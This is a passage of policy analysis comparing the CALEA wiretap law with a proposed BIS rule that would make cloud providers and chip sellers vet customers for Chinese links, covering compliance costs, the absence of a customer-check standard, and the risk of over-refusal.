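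Cloud companies and chip sellers also have nothing like CALEA's $500 million fund. Large companies can probably absorb the cost of the checks, but a small neocloud has fewer lawyers to trace who owns its customers. If it depends on Chinese tenants, losing them will cost it far more than the paperwork. Carriers did not lose customers because of CALEA, so money for new software met most of their objections.

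It would be harder to find a substitute for CALEA's technical standard. BIS has a precise measure of computing power but no agreed test of how thoroughly a data centre must investigate its customers. It asks for "sufficient information". CALEA's safe harbour protected carriers that followed the industry's standard, but a chip seller cannot be sure that BIS will accept its customer records, however extensive they are. The industry and BIS could develop a standard together, as banks and their regulators have done for money-laundering checks. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, a month before existing data centres need their licences.

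Carriers also had a long-standing duty to serve the public, so they could not simply disconnect a type of customer who caused them legal trouble. Cloud companies can usually choose their customers. This makes the remote access rule easier to enforce, because a cautious provider can refuse any business with Chinese links instead of applying for a licence, and while chips are scarce it can soon find another customer for them. But it may also refuse companies the rule was never meant to affect, such as a Singaporean firm with a small Chinese shareholder, and that firm would have no right to demand service.
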